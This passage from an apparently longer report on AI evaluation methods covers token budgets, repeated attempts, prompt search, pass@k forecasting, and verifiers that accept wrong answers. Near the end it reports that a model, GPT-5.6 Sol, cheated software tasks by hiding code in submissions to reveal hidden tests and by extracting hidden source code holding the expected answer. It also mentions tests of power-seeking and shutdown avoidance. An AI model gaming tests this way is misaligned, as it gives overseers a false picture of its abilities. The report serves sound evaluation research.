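| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the software and mathematics tasks, dividing a small budget made the attempts too short to be useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could give a complete answer in few tokens, so ten separate attempts helped much more.

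The HealthBench result needs more caution. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median score in their tests. Their grader was often wrong, but they argue that its errors cancel out because it scored answers too high about as often as too low. The errors cancel in an average, but ten attempts give more chances for one score to be too high, so part of the gain may come from grading errors.

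Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the comparison covers only 12 problems. In an experiment on a current model, repetition might therefore compare less favorably with longer attempts than Wei and colleagues found.

Long attempts can also include a simple form of rewriting. After each submission, McFadyen and colleagues prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Allowing more submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the agent learned whether its answers were correct and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16 points with that feedback and 13 points without it.

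But the agent often stopped producing new answers before it had used all its tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the software stopped at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens would probably not have helped in those cases. A new prompt with specific advice might have helped, but McFadyen and colleagues didn't test that.

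### How a small budget can favour the wrong prompt

Which of two prompts performs better can depend on the token budget. Suppose one prompt tells the agent to submit the first plausible answer, and each attempt takes 500,000 tokens and succeeds 5% of the time. Another prompt tells the agent to test its work, and each attempt takes 5 million tokens but succeeds 50% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that attempts are independent.

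| Total budget | Quick prompt | Careful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10% (2 attempts) | 0% (unfinished) |
| 5 million tokens | 40% (10 attempts) | 50% (1 attempt) |
| 10 million tokens | 64% (20 attempts) | 75% (2 attempts) |

An evaluator who compared the prompts at a budget of 1 million tokens would choose the quick one and then underestimate the model at larger budgets. A search that scores every new prompt with a small budget could repeat this mistake, because it would discard careful prompts that need more tokens to work.

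A larger token budget doesn't always help either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports tests on Cybench and BOTS v1, a set of tasks in which agents investigate security incidents. Extra tokens helped on Cybench by giving agents more chances to recover from errors. On BOTS v1, agents often used them for more searches after missing an important piece of information. A prompt that directed the agent to that information might help more.

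Irregular's measure, cost per success, is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It can help an evaluator choose a budget for each attempt. AISI explains that the cost per success is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as a larger budget lets more succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. In the example, the quick and careful prompts both use 10 million tokens per success, so they are equally efficient over many tasks, even though the careful prompt is more likely to solve any one task within 5 million tokens.

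### When another turn makes the answer worse

A model given more turns can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b revise their answers over 12 turns. The tasks covered coding, mathematics and scientific ideas, with 50 in each area. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction, which was either vague, such as "improve it", or specific, such as "elaborate on each step".

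On coding tasks, correctness was usually highest at the start and then fell sharply. When the instruction was to make the code faster, Claude's first answers passed the tests 90% of the time, but its success rate often fell to almost zero by the fourth turn. In mathematics, accuracy averaged over all the instructions rose in later turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. By the last turn, asking for more detail had raised accuracy to 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama, while asking for a different method often left it below 20%.

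Coding performance collapsed partly because the model no longer saw the original problem after the first turn, so it could easily remove or change something the tests required. An ordinary prompt search, such as the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps the task description and starts again from it. The mathematics results also need checking, because a Gemini model judged whether the answers were correct. Llama, a small model, surprisingly beat Claude on very difficult problems, and longer explanations may have influenced the judge.

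Javaji and colleagues score the model's latest answer, whereas an evaluator with a verifier can keep a correct answer from any earlier turn. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change. Extra turns can therefore show that a model can produce a correct answer, while making its final answer less reliable for a user who can't check it.

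### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares rewriting, repetition and longer attempts at equal cost on a current frontier model. An evaluator who wanted to do so would run the same model on the same tasks in three ways:

- *Repetition.* The agent starts again with the original prompt after each failure.
- *A longer attempt.* The agent continues from where it was, after learning that its answer was wrong.
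- *Rewriting.* The agent starts again with a prompt that a model has revised after reading the failed attempt.

A fourth version should use new wordings written without knowledge of the failures. Faghih and colleagues found that five paraphrases usually succeeded more often than five attempts with one wording, so rewriting might help just by adding variety. If prompts based on the failures did no better than paraphrases written without that knowledge, the advice in the failure-based prompts would have added nothing.

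All versions being compared need the same total budget, including the tokens used to read failures and write new prompts. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* points out that agents also spend money on tools, and that parallel attempts often repeat the same tool calls, so the evaluator should count the cost of both tokens and tools. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends comparing budgets by calculating what the score would have been if completed attempts had stopped earlier. This avoids running a new set of attempts for each budget, where differences due to chance could be mistaken for an effect of the budget.

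The budget must also be large enough for a current model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests recent agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with a target of 100 million tokens per task. Each agent runs five times on each of 14 open-ended, automatically scored problems. If an agent stops early, the researchers resume the same session so it can use the rest of its budget. An evaluator could add prompt rewriting to this design and run the full sequence of rewritten prompts several times from the beginning.

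But fourteen problems would be too few to detect a small advantage. Suppose two methods have the same success rate but get different results on 10% of tasks. With one run of each method, the typical error in the gap between their scores would be about 5 points with 36 tasks and 1 point with 1,000. The tasks would also have to be resettable and hard enough that the model often fails at first, since rewriting the prompt can't help with a task the model has already solved.

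The evaluator should report each method's average score and which tasks it solved. Rewriting might score no higher than repetition on average but still solve a few tasks that the other methods never solve. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate attempts solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. The same rule would work here, with each full sequence of rewritten prompts counting as one attempt.

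## Forecasting success beyond the attempts made

Evaluators want to use a limited search to predict what a larger one would find. Suppose a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts with the same prompt. If its success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore rule out a higher success rate with 95% confidence.

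A model with a success rate at the 1% limit would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Even a model with a 0.1% success rate would have a 63% chance of doing so, and a 74% chance of failing all of its first 300 attempts. The evaluator's result is therefore consistent with a model that will probably succeed in a larger search, as well as with one that never will.

After *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one success in *k* new attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*). When *k* equals *n*, this limit is 95%, so even a long run of failures does little to rule out a success in the same number of new attempts. The evaluator would need about 58,000 failures to bring the limit for 1,000 new attempts down to 5%.

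Few evaluators can run that many attempts on every task. Forecasting methods are meant to work with fewer attempts by using results from many tasks at once.

### Why the last tasks take so many attempts

Tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. The model solves most of the easy ones in the first few attempts, so the remaining tasks are harder on average, and each further attempt solves a smaller share of them. If every task had the same success rate *p*, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts would instead fall exponentially, as (1 − *p*)^*k*.

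The Beta distribution is a common way to describe success rates that vary between tasks. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives a success rate *p* the density

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the number that makes the total probability 1. A small α puts many tasks close to a success rate of zero. To find the average share unsolved after *k* attempts, multiply this density by (1 − *p*)^*k* and integrate over *p*. The multiplication only raises β by *k*, so the result is

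share unsolved = B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)

For large *k*, the unsolved share is close to a constant times *k*^(−α). This is a power law, so each doubling of *k* divides the unsolved share by the same factor. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) point out that halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α). That is twice as many attempts if α is 1, four times if α is 1/2, and sixteen times if α is 1/4.

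The table compares three benchmarks on which a model solves half the tasks in one attempt.

| Attempts per task | Unsolved if every task has a 50% success rate | Unsolved if α = β = 1 | Unsolved if α = β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | almost none | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% | 1.8% |

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that the power law depends on how success rates are distributed near zero, so the full distribution doesn't have to be exactly Beta. The unsolved share falls as *k*^(−*b*) for large *k* if the density near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. A long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on the tasks the model hardly ever solves, and a limited search provides the least information about those.

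Some tasks may be impossible for the model, in which case the share of unsolved tasks levels off at the share of impossible ones as the number of attempts grows. An evaluator with a few dozen attempts per task usually can't tell a task with a success rate of zero from one with a success rate of 0.1%.

### Results from 10,000 attempts per task

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured these curves directly. They ran the same prompt up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and up to 250 times on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software. The share of problems solved at least once kept rising in nearly every test:

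- On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.
- On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.
- On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of the curves. If *c* is the share of problems solved within *k* attempts each, then log *c* ≈ *a* × *k*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. When most problems are solved, the unsolved share approximately follows a power law in *k*.

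Results for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how well such a trend can be extrapolated. On 128 MATH problems, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% after 100 attempts to 6.7% after 1,000. If it had fallen by the same factor again, it would have reached 2.6% after 10,000, compared with the actual figure of 1.6%. The difference is only one or two problems, so the forecast was good for the benchmark as a whole, but it couldn't be used to predict which problems the model would eventually solve.

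The formula fitted less well elsewhere, most noticeably on MiniF2F-MATH, where the model has to write formal proofs that a computer can check. On CodeContests, all eight Pythia models failed every problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. With no successes, the evaluator has no curve to extend and can only use the run of failures to set an upper limit on the success rate, which here is about 0.03% for each problem.

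Errors in the verifier can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Llama-3-70B-Instruct left only one of 128 GSM8K problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems had correct solutions that failed the tests. An evaluator should check for such errors before treating an unsolved problem as beyond the model.

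Developers could also forecast how often a larger model will succeed when given repeated attempts. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used one formula to predict pass rates from both the computing power used in training and the number of attempts. They fitted it to results from smaller training runs and up to 32 attempts on the programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex. Its predictions for larger runs or more attempts had an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

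### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting from the success rates of individual tasks instead of extending the average curve. They fit a distribution to those rates, treating any task with no successes in *n* attempts as having an unknown rate below 1/*n*. The fitted distribution gives a forecast for any number of attempts *k*. On simulated data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit to the average curve.

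In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise both approaches. A straight-line fit treats the pass@k values for different *k* as separate measurements, although they all come from the same attempts. Its forecasts often exceed 100%, and it may pick up a trend that holds only for small *k*. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues bins success rates in a way that gives too much weight to very hard tasks, so it tends to underestimate pass@k for large *k*.

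Kazdan and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, choose one with the fewest attempts. Continue until the budget runs out.
2. Find the α and β that make the results most likely. For a task with *s* successes in *b* attempts, the likelihood is C(*b*, *s*) × B(α + *s*, β + *b* − *s*) / B(α, β), which is the Beta-binomial distribution.
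3. Forecast pass@k as 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β).

The first step uses most of the attempts on hard tasks. Once the model has solved an easy task, that task gets no more attempts until the model has solved the others as many times. This makes sense because pass@1000 is nearly the same for success rates of 25% and 75%, but very different for 0.01% and 1%.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on data that included Brown and colleagues' MATH and CodeContests results. They used at most 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per problem, to forecast success within up to 1,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were generally closer than those of earlier methods to the results from all 10,000 attempts per problem. For some models, the mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the earlier methods, so a typical error was about a third as large.

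They also simulated 64 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and allowed 256 attempts in total. The typical error in pass@1000 was 0.2 points with the full method and 0.4 points when every task got the same number of attempts. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, also with equal attempts, was typically off by 17 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better fit rather than from concentrating attempts on hard tasks. But this simulation suited the new method, because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution, with α and β both equal to 1.

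In a later paper, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) report forecast errors for individual benchmarks. They fitted a Beta-binomial distribution to the results expected from 64 attempts per task and compared its forecasts with estimates from 10,000 attempts. They gave every task the same number of attempts, so the comparison tests the distribution but not the adaptive sampling.

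| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

All four forecasts of pass@1000 are within about 4 percentage points of the actual values, which would be accurate enough for comparing models. But the GSM8K forecast is seriously wrong for judging whether any task will stay unsolved, because it puts the unsolved share about 200 times too low. The error comes from one problem, which the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth Beta curve fitted to those easy problems gives almost no probability to one that hard. Adaptive sampling would have given that problem many more attempts, which might have improved the forecast.

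A fitted distribution also changes the forecast for the task with 300 failures. If success rates across similar tasks follow a Beta distribution with α and β both equal to 1/2, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 more attempts is 52%. If both parameters are 1, the chance is 77%. These forecasts are more useful than a 95% limit that allows near-certain success, but they assume that the task resembles the others and are far too high if it belongs to a group of impossible tasks.

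### What more tasks cannot settle

Singh and Singh object that forecasts of this kind get part of their answer from the assumed distribution. In the simplest case, an evaluator runs each task once and finds that the model solves 30% of them. The average of *p* is then 0.30. For two attempts,

pass@2 = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2 × (average of *p*) − (average of *p*²)

The evaluator knows the average of *p* but not the average of *p*². If every task has a 30% success rate, the average of *p*² is 0.09 and pass@2 is 0.51. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the average of *p*² is 0.30 and pass@2 is also 0.30. Testing a million more tasks once each would measure the 30% more precisely but couldn't distinguish these two cases.

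A second run of each task would be enough to estimate pass@2, because the share of tasks solved both times estimates the average of *p*², but it would leave pass@3 uncertain. Suppose the model's average success rate is about 30% and it solves 18% of tasks on both runs. It might have a 60% success rate on half the tasks and be unable to solve the rest, making pass@3 about 0.47. Or it might always solve about 15% of the tasks and solve the others 17% of the time, making pass@3 about 0.52. With only one run per task, pass@3 could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.66.

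Singh and Singh prove the general result. With *n* runs per task, the counts of successes determine the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*^*n*. These averages are enough to calculate pass@k when *k* is no larger than *n*. For larger *k*, the counts are usually consistent with a range of pass@k values, however many tasks the evaluator tests. One exception is when the model succeeds on every run of an unlimited number of tasks, in which case every success rate must be 100%.

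They then calculated this range for Brown and colleagues' results. The table shows the share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Its second column differs slightly from the earlier table because it counts a task with no successes in 10,000 attempts as having a success rate of exactly zero, while the earlier table allows for a small positive rate.

| Benchmark and model | Estimate from 10,000 runs | Range allowed by 16 runs | Range allowed by 64 runs |
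|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 runs per task, an evaluator can hardly distinguish some tasks whose forecasts differ greatly. If a model's success rate is 0.5% on one task and 0.01% on another, it has a 92% chance of failing all 16 runs on the first and a 99.8% chance on the second. In 1,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the first task but have only about a 10% chance of solving the second.

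The narrow ranges for 64 runs suggest that a moderate number of runs can sometimes be enough. But these ranges assume that the evaluator knows the exact proportion of tasks with each number of successes, which would take an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Singh and Singh also give a 95% confidence interval that allows for a limited number of tasks. With 16 runs on each of 128 tasks, the typical interval for Llama-3-8B on MATH is from practically zero to 42% of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts. This method uses only the number of tasks with no successes, so one that used all the success counts might give a considerably narrower interval.

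Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. Bay and Yearick calculate that about two runs per task are enough to measure average accuracy on the benchmarks they studied, and that the rest of the budget should go to new tasks. Forecasting pass@1000 requires many more runs per task.

Singh and Singh ask evaluators who use Beta-binomial forecasts to report them separately from what the runs establish directly, along with the range that the same results allow without the assumed distribution. If a forecast correctly predicts new results at a larger budget, that is evidence for it, but checking this requires running at least some of the attempts that the forecast was meant to avoid.

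### From more attempts to more prompts

A similar approach can forecast the best result from a larger number of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied rare responses that a developer might miss in a small test, such as instructions for making a dangerous substance. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would give such a response. They used the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

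Let *q*(*n*) be the success rate that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*, −log *q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. A graph of log(−log *q*(*n*)) against log *n* is then a straight line. They fit this line to only the ten best prompts and extend it to larger *n*.

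Suppose an evaluator tests 100 prompts and finds that one in 10 succeeds at least 0.01% (10^−4) of the time and one in 100 succeeds at least 1% (10^−2) of the time. Going from one in 10 to one in 100 halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 1,000 will succeed at least 10% (10^−1) of the time, and one in 10,000 about 32% of the time. These invented numbers show how an evaluator can test prompts that nearly always fail and still forecast that a much larger sample will contain one that succeeds far more often.

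In Jones and colleagues' main test, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested four models and, to save computation, measured the probability of one particular sentence instead of sampling full answers. They then fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the errors larger than a factor of ten must often have been in the thousands. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the ten best. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer checking whether a model is safe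 to release.

Sampling full answers is closer to what most evaluators do. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the best prompt's success rate were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, using 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's background instructions to a model). The average error was 5 points across all the questions, but 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had made the model choose the answer in question more than half the time. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the small test has found no problem.

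The largest samples in these tests were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to millions or billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive. The line is also fitted to only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

### Why an adaptive search is harder to forecast

Forecasts for repeated attempts assume that each task's success rate stays the same. This seems reasonable when the prompt doesn't change. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, and each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

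An iterative search changes the prompt, so the success rate can change. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods, including those where a model reflects on its mistakes or repairs code after seeing error messages.

The forecasts for prompts have a similar limitation. Jones and colleagues assume that the small and large samples come from one fixed distribution, as when the same model writes every prompt from the same instructions. Suppose the best of 100 such prompts has a 1% success rate. The forecast describes what would happen if the model wrote 10,000 more prompts in the same way. An iterative search would instead show the best prompt to the proposer and ask for improvements. A typical prompt in the next round might then succeed 1% of the time, a rate that only one in 100 of the original prompts reached. The line fitted to the first round would no longer describe the prompts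 the search produces.

Fitting a new line to all the prompts so far wouldn't solve this. The ten best might all be revisions of the same prompt, but the method treats them as ten separate draws. They would contain much less information than ten prompts written independently. The slope would also partly reflect how quickly the proposer had been improving, and that rate may not continue.

A forecast could err in either direction. One based on the 50 instructions that Yang and colleagues generated without scores would probably have been too low for the OPRO search, which soon found a much better instruction. In GEPA's comparison, one search made early progress and then got stuck, so a forecast that extended that progress would have been too high.

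Even with two fixed prompt writers, it is difficult to predict which will do better. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Their choices were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, their choices were right 79% of the time.

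An evaluator can still get independent attempts by counting each whole search as one attempt. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 separate searches from scratch, each with 50 rounds of one attempt, and none succeeds. The 95% upper limit on the chance that another such search would succeed is 14%. If the same 1,000 failures had been independent attempts with one prompt, the upper limit on that prompt's success rate would have been 0.3%. The 14% limit applies only to searches of 50 rounds with the same proposer and the same feedback, so it doesn't cover longer searches or searches with a better proposer.

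## When a success found by search is not evidence of capability

A success found by prompt search can overstate what a model can do, although evaluators often treat it as a safe lower bound. It seems more conclusive than a run of failures, after which the next prompt might still work. But the best score may be partly luck, the answer may be a guess, the verifier may have accepted a wrong answer, or the prompt may have contained the solution. An evaluator can check for each of these.

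### The best of many scores

Suppose an evaluator scores 50 prompts on 100 tasks each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, so each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will average about 71%, which is 2.25 standard errors too high. Reporting 71% would overstate the model's accuracy by 11 points, even though the model did solve those 71 tasks.

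The best score overstates true accuracy more when more prompts are tried, and less when each prompt is tested on more tasks. The table gives the average best score when every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%.

| Prompts tried | 100 tasks per prompt | 1,000 tasks per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.9% | 65.0% |

The remedy is to run the winning prompt on new tasks. Its average score there is 60%, however many prompts the search tried.

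In a real search, the errors are not independent, because the evaluator usually tests every prompt on the same tasks. If half the variance of the errors is common to all 50 prompts, the best score averages 68% instead of 71%. The prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for both:

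overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between prompts. *κ* is the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 2.25 for 50. When all the prompts are equally good, *h*² is 0 and the best prompt's lead is entirely luck. If the prompts' true accuracies instead vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same as the independent error in each score, then *h*² is 1/2 and *σ* is 6.9 points. The best of 50 prompts then scores about 76% but has a true accuracy of about 68%, so only about half of its lead over the average prompt is real.

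Hu and Tang measured the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. When that set had 16 tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 tasks kept out of the search. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so there were many chances for a rewrite that was no better to be kept because of a lucky score. With 16 validation tasks, validation scores also overstated the gain by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

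Other searches on small sets have gone wrong in similar ways. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, a gain of five to seven points on 20 consultations did not appear on 47 new ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each solved 16 of 24 development tasks, but their scores on 120 new tasks were 8.3 points apart. Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's instructions often scored 5 to 20% higher on the training questions than on the test questions. They argue that this does little harm to the choice of instruction if every candidate's score is too high by a similar amount. Even if they are right, the evaluator can't report the training score as the model's accuracy.

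Tasks count as new only if the search never uses them. An evaluator who checks the test score after every round and keeps the best prompt is using the test set as another development set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends scoring the original prompt on the test set before the search begins, so that the evaluator needs only one more run at the end. A small unused test set removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused tasks, the estimated gain was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

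When a search looks for a prompt that solves a single task, there are no held-out tasks on which to test the prompt it finds. If each of 50 prompts has a 2% chance of solving the task and the model tries each one once, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The evaluator can correctly report that the model solved the task within 50 attempts, but would be wrong to conclude that the successful prompt is a good one. Running that prompt another 20 times would usually expose the mistake, since a prompt with a 2% success rate will fail all 20 times about two-thirds of the time.

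### Guessing

A model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right. In 16 independent tries, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%, so a pass@16 of 99% on a four-option test is not evidence that the model can do better than guessing.

Guessing is even more efficient in an iterative search. If the model is told that an answer was wrong, it can rule that answer out, so four attempts are enough to get any four-option question right. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions on Humanity's Last Exam helped much more when the agent was told whether each answer was correct, and this kind of elimination may explain part of that result.

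Guessing can also work on questions without listed options. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. A model's guesses are better than random, because small and round numbers are more common as answers. Pythia-160M may have guessed the answers to some of the MATH problems it solved at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The evaluator should therefore compare the model with a guesser that gets the same number of attempts and the same feedback. On a multiple-choice test, the number of correct attempts is more informative than whether any attempt was correct. A random guesser gets four out of 16 attempts right on average, and gets at least ten right only 0.16% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, it would usually not get ten attempts right on any question.

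A prompt can also raise a score by improving the model's guesses. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a search on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The correct answer is usually "yes" or "no", but occasionally "unknown". The search produced a prompt that told the model never to answer "unknown". This instruction is wrong, but it improved accuracy on the more common answers.

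The false instruction may have made the model work harder as well as guess better. With a more accurate instruction, the model often gave up early and answered "unknown". Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer would expose the problem, because a model that follows the false instruction fails every puzzle whose correct answer is "unknown".

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 2% chance of giving a correct answer and a 2% chance of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The evaluator stops at the first accepted answer.

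| Attempts allowed | Chance that the verifier accepts an answer | Chance that it accepts a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 34% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

At every budget, half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts raise the evaluator's chance of getting an accepted answer, but not the chance that the answer is correct.

This is a bigger problem on tasks that the model can't solve at all. If 1% of its attempts are wrong answers that pass, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will pass. The evaluator would then credit the model with an ability it doesn't have.

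Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how much this matters for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Both have extended versions with many more tests. They collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran the extended tests to find out which accepted solutions were really correct.

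Weaker models produced solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones more often than stronger models did. For several of the weaker models, the share of solutions passing the original tests that were actually correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because unlimited attempts would guarantee only a solution that passed the original tests, not a correct one.

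In one HumanEval task, the model has to return the positive numbers from a list. One accepted solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

Answers accepted on later attempts also tend to be wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 84% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are correct. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and approaches 37% after that. The model passes most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where it is more likely to produce a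 wrong solution that passes than a correct one.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if accepting a wrong solution does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a user should make no more than five attempts with any of the four Llama and Code Llama models they tested. This limit matters to a user who has to rely on the first accepted answer, but an evaluator measuring ability can keep sampling and check every accepted answer more carefully.

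The size of the effect depends on the tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, less than 90% of the accepted solutions were correct, and tasks like these account for much of the difference between models. The experiments cover only short programs with human-written tests. A program that checks formal proofs accepts almost no wrong answers, while a language model used as a grader may accept many.

The remedy is a second, stricter check that the search doesn't use. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors if they had used the original tests both to select solutions and to score them. The second check matters even more when the search rewrites its prompts. With a fixed prompt, each sample has the same chance of being a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, but a search that keeps the prompts whose answers pass may find ones that make such errors more likely.

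### When the model cheats the test

A capable model can also look for weaknesses in the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to use its software tasks to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a 50% chance of success (AISI uses 80%). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

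The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
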